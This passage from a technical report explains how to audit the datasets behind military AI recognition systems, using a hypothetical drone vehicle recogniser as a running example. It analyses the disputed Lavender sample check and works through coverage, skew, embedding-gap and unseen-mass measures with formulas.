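Systems can also fail to detect people who are missing from their data. A network trained without images of wheelchair users may overlook them. A system that estimates civilian presence from phone activity will undercount people who have no phone, and a commander who relies on that estimate may underestimate the harm a strike will cause.

These groups are hard to record properly because annotators can rarely see a person's age, sex or disability in drone footage, so they would have to guess from clothing and movement. Those guesses would build into the labels the assumptions that the audit is supposed to test. Testers can instead film volunteers whose details they already know, including wheelchair users, people on crutches, children with their parents and people in local dress. SIPRI also suggests involving cultural and gender advisers who know the region when developers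 process the data and design the algorithm.

Staged footage covers the relevant cases but not in the proportions found in a real conflict, and pre-war statistics may not give the right proportions either. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. If the share reached 30%, testers who weighted their scores by the peacetime figure would give this group about half the weight it should have.

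More local data could correct this, but SIPRI warns that collecting them from people living in a war zone can mean more surveillance and less privacy. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* makes a related objection to merging civilian, biometric, social-media and commercial data with military data. Filming volunteers avoids much of this problem, so it makes sense to do that first.

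Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected, and they too are scarce in the data because surrender is rare. Participants at the SIPRI workshop considered a weapon that recognised surrender only by arms raised above the head, and several objected that gestures of surrender vary between cultures. An audit should check which gestures the data include and whether the labels distinguish wounded soldiers from active ones.

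A building's protection depends on what people use it for. A large hospital may carry an emblem and appear on a map, but a clinic in a school basement may have neither, and may have opened after the images were taken. The record for each site therefore needs a date and the evidence for its status. A permanent label such as "military building" would be wrong for a school that soldiers occupied in March and left in May. Participants in the SIPRI workshop judged the risk of error to be greater for temporary command posts than for weapons depots, because a system might mistake worshippers gathering at a building for enemy activity.

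SIPRI argues that leaving whole groups of civilians out of the data would itself show a failure to take the precautions the law requires, so the audit is also relevant to legal review.

### The Lavender sample check

Whether an object on a test range is a tank doesn't depend on the annotator's judgment, but annotators often infer the label "combatant" from phone records, contacts and movements. A model trained on such labels learns the annotators' rule, including its mistakes. If testers label the test set by the same rule, the model will score well for repeating those mistakes.

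The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, and the facts are in dispute. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system learned the characteristics of known militants and rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They judged 90% to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. The sources said officers later spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that he was male.

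The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it says it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and says analysts must independently verify every target. The statement does not mention a sample check or give an error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if reviews really were so brief, the likely reasons include fatigue, pressure to produce targets and too much trust in the machine.

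If the check took place as the officers described, sampling error is not the main concern. A random sample of 400 people can estimate how often the checkers would have agreed with the system across the list as it then stood, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The 10% is a share of the people on the list, not of the population. The sources said the list peaked at 37,000 people, out of about 2.3 million residents. If 10% of those listed were errors, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about one in 600 residents who were not militants, and a developer could truthfully report a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. Neither percentage shows how many militants the system missed, because the checkers sampled only people it had selected.

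The larger problem is that the checkers did not necessarily know who was a militant. Let p be the true share of militants in the sample, s the chance that a checker recognises a militant as one, and f the chance that a checker wrongly confirms someone who is not. The share that the checkers confirm is then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f, which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The reported q is 0.90. If the checkers had good independent evidence, with s at 0.95 and f at 0.10, the true share would be about 94%. If they looked at the same phone records the system had used to select these people, they would probably confirm many of its mistakes. With s at 0.98 and f at 0.70, the true share would be about 71%. The check cannot distinguish between these cases because both produce the same 90%.

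The labels in training data also depend on how a militant is defined. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Checkers who used the same loose definition would have counted the system's identification of such people as correct. "Affiliated with Hamas" could cover many more people than the lawful targets in the army's own statement of the law, which are members of organised armed groups and people taking a direct part in hostilities.

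The result would not have stayed valid for long either. According to one officer, the army lowered the rating threshold on days when it ran short of targets. Suppose 90% of the 10,000 people above the original threshold are militants, and lowering it adds another 10,000 people, 60% of whom are militants. Accuracy over the whole list falls to 75%, although the original check was sound. The short reviews that the officers described could not have revealed this fall, because confirming that a person is male does not show whether he is a militant.

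A better check would use evidence the system had not used and mix in people it had not selected, so that the checkers could not tell who had been selected. Testers would repeat the check whenever the threshold or the definition changed, and would let the checkers answer "unknown". If the checkers confirmed 320 of 400 people, ruled out 40 and could not decide about the other 40, the accuracy for that sample would be between 80% and 90%, assuming the definite answers were right.

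## Measuring skew and missing combinations from a dataset's records

Once auditors have checked the origin of the images and the reliability of the labels, they can count what the dataset contains. They start from a table with one row per image and one column per factor. For the drone recogniser, three of the 20,000 rows might look like this:

| Frame | Vehicle type | Ground | Light | Weather | Viewing angle | Concealment |
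|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00417 | Tank | Grass | Day | Clear | Under 30° | None |
| 09352 | Civilian car | Paving | Twilight | Clear | 45–60° | None |
| 18806 | Air-defence vehicle | Grass | Day | Snow | 30–45° | None |

Vehicle type is also the label. A buyer can make the counts without the pixels or the trained network, even if the supplier keeps the network secret. The counts can reveal skew, such as tanks that nearly always stand on grass, and missing combinations, such as snow at night.

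### Balance, diversity and parity

DataEval (2026) is open-source software for analysing image datasets. The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office helped fund it. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of DataEval's documentation, gives formulas for three checks on skew.

Balance measures how much a factor would help someone guess the label. It is based on mutual information:

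I(Y; M) = Σ P(y, m) × log₂[P(y, m) / (P(y) × P(m))]

Here Y is the label, M is the factor, and the sum includes every pairing of their values. If the two are unrelated, P(y, m) equals P(y) × P(m), so every logarithm is zero. DataEval divides the total by the smaller of the two entropies, H(Y) and H(M). Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before anyone looks:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Despite the name, a high balance score means an unbalanced dataset.

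Take 1,000 of the frames, half showing tanks and half showing civilian cars:

| | Grass | Paving |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 450 | 50 |
| Civilian car | 50 | 450 |

If vehicle and ground were unrelated, each cell would hold 250 frames. The mutual information is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53. Both entropies are 1, because vehicles and ground each split evenly, so the balance score is also 0.53. Even at this moderate-looking score, a network that ignored the vehicles and used only the ground would be right on 900 of the 1,000 frames.

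An overall score can hide a problem with a rare vehicle type. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 frames show snow, and 200 of those show air-defence vehicles, which appear in no other weather. The other 800 snow frames show the remaining types in their usual proportions. The balance score between vehicle type and weather is then only about 0.16. DataEval also scores each class separately against all the others, and the score for air-defence vehicles is about 0.55.

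A high score can also mean little. DataEval doesn't adjust balance for chance, so a factor with many values and few images of each tends to score too high. In the extreme case where each flight followed a single vehicle, the flight number determines the label and scores 1, as it would in any dataset collected that way.

Diversity ignores the label and measures how evenly the images are spread over a factor's values. By default, DataEval uses the inverse Simpson index,

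d = 1 / (N × Σ p_i²),

where N is the number of values and p_i is the share of images with value i. It then rescales the index to run from 0 to 1:

d′ = (dN − 1) / (N − 1)

The drone dataset is 95% clear and 5% snow. The squared proportions add up to 0.905, so dN is about 1.105, and with N at 2 the score is about 0.1. DataEval defines N as the number of unique values, so the score can hide a missing condition. A dataset split evenly between clear weather and snow would score a perfect 1 even if it had no rain. If auditors add rain as an empty third value, the score drops to 0.5.

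A perfect score isn't always desirable, because it would require equal amounts of clear weather, rain and snow. Few valleys have that mix, so a representative dataset would usually score lower.

Parity, which DataEval still marks as experimental, tests the same link as balance, but in a form that suits a formal threshold. It uses Cramér's V:

V = √[(χ²/n) / min(r − 1, c − 1)]

Here n is the number of images, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns in the table of counts. To get χ², auditors take the difference between each cell's count and the count expected if there were no link, square it, divide by the expected count and add up the results. In the table of tanks and cars, every count differs by 200 from the expected 250, so χ² is 4 × 200²/250 = 640 and V is √0.64 = 0.8. After DataEval's correction for bias, V is still 0.80. The software flags a factor if V exceeds 0.3 and a separate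 significance test gives a p-value below 0.05. In its scoring guide, a score above 0.5 counts as a strong association. The same table scored 0.53 on balance, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.

Parity needs at least five images in every cell. If a cell has fewer, DataEval gives a warning but still calculates the score. Five frames of one parked tank, taken within a second, would satisfy this rule. Ground cover rarely changes much within a flight, so it's safer to count flights. If the 1,000 frames came from 20 flights, the four cells might hold 9, 1, 1 and 9 flights. V would still be about 0.8, but two cells would have too few cases. The software also removes empty rows before it calculates V, so the score doesn't show when a condition is missing altogether.

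All three checks use only the records. If tanks and grass are strongly linked in the records, the network could learn to rely on grass, but only a test of the trained network can show whether it does.

### Counting missing combinations

The totals on a data card don't show which conditions never occur together. Software testers have long had this problem, since a program may work with either of two settings but crash when a user chooses both. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables. About 18% of the pairs of variables had at least one combination of values that none of the tests covered.

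Combinatorial coverage puts a number on this. For combinations of t values, it is

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where U_t is the set of all valid combinations of that size, D_t is the set that occurs in dataset D, and the bars mean "the number of". The recogniser's six factors have 273 valid pairs of values. Suppose the snow frames show all eight vehicle types, but only on grass, by day, from less than 45 degrees below the horizontal and without concealment. The missing pairs are then:

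| Reason for the gap | Missing pairs |
|---|---|
| No rain in the dataset | 23 |
| Snow only on grass, by day, from under 45° and without concealment | 10 |
| Air-defence vehicles only in those snow frames | 11 |

If the clear frames supply all the other pairs, the dataset contains 229 of the 273, or 84%. The 11 pairs in the last row are easy to overlook. Auditors who checked only the weather would notice that air-defence vehicles never appear in clear conditions, but would miss that they also never appear at night, on paving or under a net.

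Coverage falls quickly as the combinations get larger. Even if the clear frames showed the other seven vehicle types in every combination of ground, light, angle and concealment, the dataset would contain only 84% of pairs, 70% of triples and 30% of full combinations. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, report a similar decline in tests that engineers wrote by hand for Bombardier Transportation, where coverage averaged 78.6% for pairs, 57% for triples and 40.2% for combinations of four. A coverage figure is therefore nearly meaningless without the size of the combinations.

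An average over all pairs also hides which two factors have the lowest coverage. Weather and ground cover have 12 possible pairs of values, and the drone dataset contains only five of them, or 42%. Kuhn and colleagues emphasize the lowest figure for any two factors because it shows where there is the least evidence.

### How the list of values changes the score

The denominator of the coverage score is the number of possible combinations, which depends on the values the auditors allow for each factor. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) uses a toy dataset of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, with hair, live birth and habitat as the factors. If ocean and woods are the only habitats allowed, the animals cover 10 of 12 possible pairs of values, or 83%. The documentation for *CODEX*, a free coverage tool from Virginia Tech's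 National Security Institute (vtnsi), uses the same four animals but also allows desert and arctic as habitats, which lowers the score to 10 of 20, or 50%.

CODEX can also take its list of values from the dataset, but that would be a mistake for the drone recogniser. Because the dataset has no examples of rain, rain would disappear from the list, leaving 250 possible pairs and raising coverage from 84% to 92%.

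A missing factor causes a similar problem. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. The drone recogniser's list couldn't reveal that gap because it has no factor for cloud.

Auditors also have to decide whether to include the label, which CODEX can either require in every pair or leave out. In the drone dataset, 125 of the 144 pairs that include vehicle type are present (87%), compared with 104 of the other 129 (81%). If the images haven't been labelled yet, auditors can only use the count without labels.

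With six factors, a program can list every combination. For larger tables, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish developed efficient ways to search for poorly covered combinations. Defence testers have taken an interest in these methods too. Staff from the Pentagon's operational test office attended the first workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's project in September 2024, according to its project page, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*.

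### Comparing two datasets

In 2021 Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure that compares one dataset with another. Set-difference coverage is

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|,

which is the share of the combinations in dataset T that dataset S lacks. Typically S is the training data and T comes from the place where someone wants to use the system.

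Suppose a unit brings back labelled images from a winter exercise. They show tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, military trucks and civilian cars, all in snow. The ground is grass or woodland, the images were taken in daylight, at twilight or at night, and the camera points down at less than 45 degrees. Some vehicles are under cut branches and the rest are in the open. If every pairing of these values occurs, the exercise images contain 79 pairs. The developers' dataset lacks four of them: snow with woodland, with twilight, with night and with cut branches. The set-difference coverage is 4/79, or about 5%.

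The score makes the gap look harmless because it counts kinds of combination, not how many images contain them. If the exercise images are spread evenly over these values, only one in 12 shows a vehicle on grass, by day and in the open. The other 92% contain at least one pair that the developers' data lack. Auditors should report this percentage alongside the score.

The measure also changes if the two datasets are swapped. The exercise images lack 154 (67%) of the 229 pairs in the developers' data. This figure is high because the exercise covered a narrow range of conditions, which is not a problem for the recogniser.

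### The rotated-digit experiment

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration, using handwritten digits, that coverage can track errors. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, they trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images at each angle.

The researchers described each image by four factors. The first three were which digit it was, whether it belonged to a group of digits with closed loops, and how dense the ink was. The fourth came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. The researchers reduced each list to two numbers, which placed every image at a point in a square. They then divided the square into 25 regions and used each image's region as its fourth factor.

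| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images | Share of rotated pairs missing from the upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 95% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 27% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 75° | 20% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 17% | 0.28 | 0.09 |

As accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, set-difference coverage rose steadily from 0 to 0.28. That score is the share of pairs in the training data that were missing from the rotated images. Someone about to use the network would care more about the reverse, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data. That share stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for all the rotated sets and didn't follow the fall in accuracy.

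Cody and colleagues also divided the images at each angle into covered and uncovered groups, which gives better evidence because the rotation is the same in both. An image counted as covered if all six of its pairs occurred in the upright data. At 45 degrees, the model scored 49% on the 8,317 covered images and 18% on the other 1,683. It scored lower on the uncovered images at every angle.

Coverage therefore identified harder images, but it did not explain most of the loss in accuracy. At 45 degrees, accuracy fell by half even on the covered images. If accuracy on all 10,000 images had matched that on the covered ones, the overall score would have been 49% instead of 44%, so the uncovered images account for only about five of the 55 points lost.

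None of the three simple factors captures rotation, because a rotated 8 is still an 8, with the same loops and nearly the same amount of ink. Only the learned region reflects rotation, and in initial experiments the correlation between coverage and error disappeared when the researchers left that factor out. The drone recogniser's list has the same weakness because it omits smoke.

Another experiment compared a network trained on digits at 15 degrees with one trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, using test images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The set-difference scores were almost the same, at 0.078 and 0.070, but the number of test images containing an uncovered pair fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and accuracy on covered images rose from 75% to 85%. Coverage alone probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the second network had a third more training images and had trained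 on 30-degree digits, which made up a third of the test images.

### Aircraft in two parts of California

Lanus and colleagues tested set-difference coverage on satellite images, using a network that decided whether each image contained an aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes the test, which used about 22,000 images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California. Each image's record contained 12 colour statistics, such as its average redness and how much its brightness varied. The researchers sorted each statistic's values into three bins and paired each bin with the label, plane or no plane, which gave 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

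| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs present | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Of these, missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The network trained on southern images got about 93% of the northern ones right, against a target of 98%. Lanus and Freeman report that performance dropped in this case but not when a network trained on northern images was tested on southern ones. That matches the coverage scores, since the northern images contained nearly all the pairs found in the southern ones. The southern images lacked eight of the northern pairs, all of which involved planes.

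This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test used only one pair of regions and a random guess would get the direction right half the time. The factors are also hard to act on. An officer who learns that the northern planes are in unusually dark images still doesn't know whether to collect data in winter, at dusk or over different ground.

The researchers then picked 157 northern images with five-value combinations missing from the southern set, added them to the training data and retrained the network. Accuracy on the remaining northern images reached 97%, compared with 95% when they added 157 images at random.

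Part of this advantage may come from an easier test. The researchers removed the added images from the northern test set, and in the first case these were probably among the hardest. If a network scores 95% on a test of 10,000 images, removing 157 that it gets wrong raises its score to about 96.5%. To rule this out, the researchers would need to score both networks on the same images.

In the digit experiments, however, accuracy got worse when Cody, Lanus and colleagues mixed uncovered images into random samples for retraining. Choosing images from the wider regions around the gaps worked better, possibly because isolated odd cases distorted what the network had learned.

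### Does coverage predict error?

Li and colleagues, in a critique quoted by Cody, Lanus and colleagues, doubted that coverage was related to error. Their critique concerned measures of how thoroughly a test exercises the units inside a neural network. They argued that most possible combinations never arise from natural inputs, only from adversarial ones, which someone has altered to fool the network. Covering more combinations would then reveal little about how the network performs in ordinary use. In their initial experiments, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of natural inputs the network misclassified.

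Cody, Lanus and colleagues replied that set-difference coverage compares two sets of real inputs, so artificial combinations don't enter the calculation. This answers the first argument well. They also claimed that their digit results falsified the finding about natural inputs, but both findings can be true, because Li and colleagues measured activity inside networks and the digit study measured four properties of the images. The correlation in the digit study also rests on only seven rotation angles, and almost any quantity that grows with rotation would have correlated with error.

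Later work added evidence but did not settle the dispute. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) acknowledged that earlier results depended heavily on the dataset, and they tested six public datasets on subjects from wine to breast cancer. They separated the test items that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, then calculated the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from each group. The shares differed between the groups in almost every case, which they took as evidence that coverage can predict error.

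Group size could produce much of that difference. On the rice dataset, one classifier got 92% of about 762 test items right. The 61 or so wrong items would contain fewer combinations than the 701 right ones, whatever caused the errors. The exception, the yeast dataset, fits this explanation. The same type of classifier was right 48% of the time on it, so the two groups were almost equal in size, and the difference was close to zero.

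As a remedy, Cody and Freeman proposed metric learning, which transforms the factors so that items from different classes lie further apart. The best of three such methods increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons. However, the methods learned from the labels of all the data, including the test items, so it isn't clear how well they would work on new items.

Coverage is therefore a weak guide to how many errors a system will make, but an audit can still use it to identify conditions that a dataset cannot test. If no frame in the drone dataset combines snow with night, no score from that dataset can support a claim about the recogniser's performance on snowy nights, even if it would work in those conditions.

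The digit results also show how much depends on the choice of factors, which testers can investigate by experiment. Lanus and Freeman describe leaving one combination out of the training data, training a network from scratch and testing it on images with and without that combination. They keep everything else the same, including the number of training images, and repeat this for the other combinations.

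*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a presentation by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) with the same title as the digit study, reports results for a network that detects aircraft in satellite images. Resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of aircraft that the network found). Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. The p-value for season was 0.038, and one such result in ten tests of precision and recall could easily be chance. The result for viewing angle would not justify dropping that factor for a drone, which sees vehicles from much lower angles than a satellite does.

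The method is also expensive. Leaving out each of the drone recogniser's 273 pairs in turn would mean training 273 networks.

### How often each combination occurs

Combinatorial coverage counts a combination as present even if it occurs only once. That makes sense for ordinary software, where the same input usually triggers the same fault. But a neural network learns through repetition, so a single image of a tank under branches at night may barely change its weights.

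Rare combinations can also disappear from the test set when developers split the data. The 200 frames of air-defence vehicles in snow come from four flights. If the developers set aside a fifth of all flights at random for testing, the chance that the test set contains none of the four is about 0.8⁴, or 41%. The combination would then count as present in the full dataset even though the system was never tested on it.

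Frequency coverage measures the share of images that contain each combination. In the drone dataset, it would be 1% for air-defence vehicles in snow and 5% for snow by day. A NIST draft (2021) had already proposed comparing how often combinations occur in different classes, on the grounds that machine learning depends on how common each combination is.

In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) from Virginia Tech and NIST trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on one open dataset to test how skew in these frequencies affects performance. Skew lowered performance in some cases and raised it in others. Standard estimates of which features most influence a model did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always reduce it.

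Skew can increase measured performance. If the test data share the skew, a model that has concentrated on the common combinations may well score higher than one trained on an even mixture. Adding data with the same mix doesn't change the proportions. Doubling a dataset with 5% snow to 40,000 frames doubles the number of snow frames, but the network still trains on 19 clear frames for each one.

A pilot with one dataset can't show how common these effects are in the deep networks that recognise vehicles, so developers who find that 95% of their frames show clear weather shouldn't assume that a more even mixture will help. They can test this by training the recogniser on two sets of equal size, one with 5% snow and one with 30%, and scoring both versions on the same test images, separately for clear weather and snow.

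## Estimating the gaps that nobody listed

Combinatorial coverage can't reveal a factor that is missing from the list of conditions, such as smoke in the drone example. To look for such gaps, auditors can use a neural network to compare the images by appearance, or use the number of rare conditions in the data to estimate how likely a new condition is.

### Finding isolated images

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an image, so that similar images get similar lists. DataEval's *Embeddings* gives the typical length as 128 to 2,048 numbers. Auditors can treat each list as a point in space and measure the distances between points. If a few images show vehicles in smoke, their points may lie far from the rest even if the records never mention smoke.

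DataEval offers two tests for isolated images. The fixed-radius test flags an image if fewer than k others lie within a distance r of it, where

r = (1/√π) × [2k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n]^(1/d).

Here n is the number of images, d is the number of dimensions, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. To derive r, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, scale every dimension to run from 0 to 1, so the whole space has a volume of 1. If n points were spread evenly, a region with a volume of k/n would hold k of them on average. They double that volume to leave some margin, and r is the radius of a ball with the doubled volume. In two dimensions the ball is a circle, so πr² = 2k/n. With 20,000 images and k at 20, r is about 0.025.

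The formula works badly for real embeddings, which have many dimensions. With 512 dimensions, r is about 5.4, but two random points in that space are typically about 9.2 apart. The test would flag every image in an evenly spread dataset, because almost all of each ball lies outside the space. Real embeddings tend to cluster in a small part of the space, where the test may flag nothing at the same radius.

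The nearest-neighbour test avoids this by measuring the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour and flagging the images with the largest distances. Auditors choose what share to flag. At 1%, the default in an older version of DataEval, the test flags 200 of the 20,000 drone frames regardless of the dataset's quality. Auditors can therefore use it to find images to inspect, but not to judge whether the dataset as a whole is good enough.

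Both tests can miss gaps in video data. The drone dataset has 50 frames from each flight, so a frame from the only smoky flight has 49 near-identical neighbours and passes when k is 20. Auditors should keep one frame per flight, or count only neighbours from other flights.

### Regions with no images

Both tests start from an existing image, so they can find a thinly populated region but not an empty one. DataEval's *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset* demonstrates this with a collection of small photographs that should contain ten classes and has several planted faults. For example, the 300 ship images were slightly altered copies of one picture, which the embeddings revealed because the ships were only 0.16 times as spread out as a typical class. But the collection had no frogs or horses, and no measurement of the images could show that. The software found those gaps only by comparing the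 labels with a list of the ten classes.

Asudeh and colleagues call a point in the space covered if at least k images lie within a set distance of it, whether or not an image lies at the point itself. To show the effect of a gap, they removed the training points around one ear of a cat in a picture, then trained models to tell whether a point lay on the cat or the background. The best model, a decision tree, missed under 5% of the cat's points overall but 54% of those in the gap, because it drew the cat's outline straight across the missing ear. If the gap had been in the middle of the cat's body, the model could have filled it in correctly. An uncovered region is therefore a risk, but a model won't necessarily fail there.

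A program can map every gap exactly in two dimensions, but not in hundreds. Most points in a large embedding space probably don't correspond to any possible photograph anyway. The definition is more useful for checking new images. If a unit brings back footage from a winter exercise, auditors can embed each frame and count how many of the developers' flights have a frame close to it. This requires the footage, but no labels or list of conditions.

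### Completeness and the three daylight campaigns

DataEval describes a vehicle dataset from three collection campaigns, in a city, its suburbs and the countryside. All three took place by day, with the same sensor, in similar weather. Each campaign supplied plenty of similar images, so a test for isolated images would find few problems, even though the dataset contains no night images.

The completeness score is meant to expose this kind of gap. It measures how many of the embedding's dimensions the images make use of. The software ranks the images along each dimension, finds the independent directions in which the ranks vary, and calculates the share v_i of the total variance that lies along each direction. The effective number of dimensions is then

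d_eff = exp(−Σ v_i × ln v_i),

and completeness is d_eff / d. Suppose the embedding has three dimensions, but the points all lie on a flat sheet and vary equally in both directions along it. The shares are ½, ½ and 0, so d_eff is 2 and completeness is 0.67. DataEval gives an example of this kind that scores 0.68, and another with points spread throughout the space that scores 0.996.

From a low score for the three campaigns, auditors could tell that the images are too alike, but not that night is the missing condition. A dataset with only one type of vehicle might also score low. There is also no established pass mark. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, found the absolute values of such scores hard to interpret and relied on comparisons between datasets. They divided the embedding space into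 cells and measured completeness as the share that contained an image. A driving dataset with 1,000 day images and 100 night images scored 0.58, and adding 1,000 synthetic night images raised this to 0.70. But on a fixed grid, adding images cannot lower the share of occupied cells. When synthetic night images replaced the day images, keeping the total the same, the score was only 0.62.

Hashemi and colleagues identified night as the gap by writing short descriptions of conditions and using a network that matches images to text. The network found the night images in the driving data with 98% precision and recall. With this method, auditors don't have to label the images, but they still have to think of including night among the descriptions.

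In the same study, such a gap distorted a test on wildlife-camera images. The test set was mostly daytime images, and a model trained only on day images scored slightly higher on it than one trained on both day and night images. On real night images, the day-only model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) below 0.1, while the other model scored about 0.45.

### How the choice of network changes the result

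Distances in an embedding depend on what the network learned to treat as similar. DataEval includes lighting changes among the irrelevant variations that embeddings suppress. A network that gives similar embeddings to images of the same tank at midnight and at noon may be excellent for recognising tanks, but those embeddings can't help auditors notice that a dataset lacks night images.

Networks can also pick up differences unrelated to the scene. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 networks and compared several of them on photographs from smartphones and other cameras. With CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera, compared with 53% for a network trained to classify images. An audit that used CLIP might therefore flag frames because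 an unusual camera took them.

According to DataEval, coverage and completeness scores reflect the limitations of the network instead of the properties of the data if the network is weak or unsuitable. The choice of formula also matters. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, using simulated data and texts whose diversity they controlled. The most common measure, the average distance between pairs, was worse than several others at detecting the differences the researchers had built in.

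Before relying on a network, auditors can take frames with known lighting and check which ones the network places nearest to the night frames, ignoring frames from the same flight. If most of these neighbours are day frames, the network is unlikely to reveal a lack of night images. This check works only for conditions the auditors have thought of, so a network that passes for night and snow may still fail for smoke.

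### Estimating the unseen mass

Auditors can estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next case belongs to a condition absent from the data. The standard estimate is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018). *STADS* uses it to estimate how likely a software test is to trigger behaviour that no earlier test has shown. Auditors don't need a list of possible conditions to use the method, but they do need a way to tell whether two frames show the same condition.

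Suppose auditors have n frames, each drawn independently. They set one aside and pretend that it has just arrived. Its condition is new if none of the other frames show it, which means that it occurs exactly once in the full set. They put the frame back and repeat this with every other frame. The share of frames that would have been new is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of conditions seen exactly once. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the estimate in this way. If condition x has probability p_x, the averages over many possible samples are:

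- Good-Turing estimate: Σ p_x × (1 − p_x)^(n − 1)
- True unseen mass: Σ p_x × (1 − p_x)^n

The exponents differ by one because each frame is compared with only n − 1 others. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but by less than 1/n.

If 150 conditions appear exactly once in 10,000 frames, each from a different flight, the estimated chance that a new frame shows a condition missing from the dataset is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. That is about one frame in 67. This figure can help developers decide whether collecting more data of the same kind is worth the cost, but it doesn't identify the missing conditions or show whether the recogniser would fail in them.

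The estimate requires independent frames, but video frames aren't independent. If conditions stay the same throughout each of the 400 flights, every condition in the 20,000-frame drone dataset appears in at least 50 frames, so none appears just once and the estimate is zero. If 60 of the flights each show a condition that no other flight shows, counting flights instead of frames gives an estimate of 60/400, or 15%.

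Pananjady and colleagues prove that this error can persist however long the sequence is. They consider a sequence that usually repeats its last value and has far more possible values than observations. If the chance of a fresh draw at each step is 2%, the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 2%, although the true unseen mass averages at least 75%. They propose leaving out the neighbouring frames along with the frame being checked. For the drone data, auditors could leave out the whole flight, or every flight over a vehicle that stayed put for a week.

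### Blind-spot mass

A condition that appears once in the training data is no longer unseen, but the network may have learned little about it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to all conditions seen fewer than τ times:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all conditions x with N(x) < τ.

P(x) is the probability of meeting condition x in use, and N(x) is the number of times x appears in the data. When τ is 1, this is the unseen mass. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each condition by the harm an error would cause, so that a rare but dangerous condition counts for more.

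They then split the system's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × A_supported + B × A_blind

A_supported is accuracy in conditions seen at least τ times, and A_blind is accuracy in the rest. If B is 20% and the recogniser scores 95% in supported conditions and 60% in the others, its overall accuracy is 88%. The formula is the same weighted average that testers use for clear weather and snow. Pal and colleagues call the formula a ceiling on accuracy, but a large B limits accuracy only if A_blind is low. A network that has seen many trucks, and many other vehicles in snow, may recognise a truck in snow after seeing very few examples of one. If A_blind is unknown, overall accuracy in this example could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

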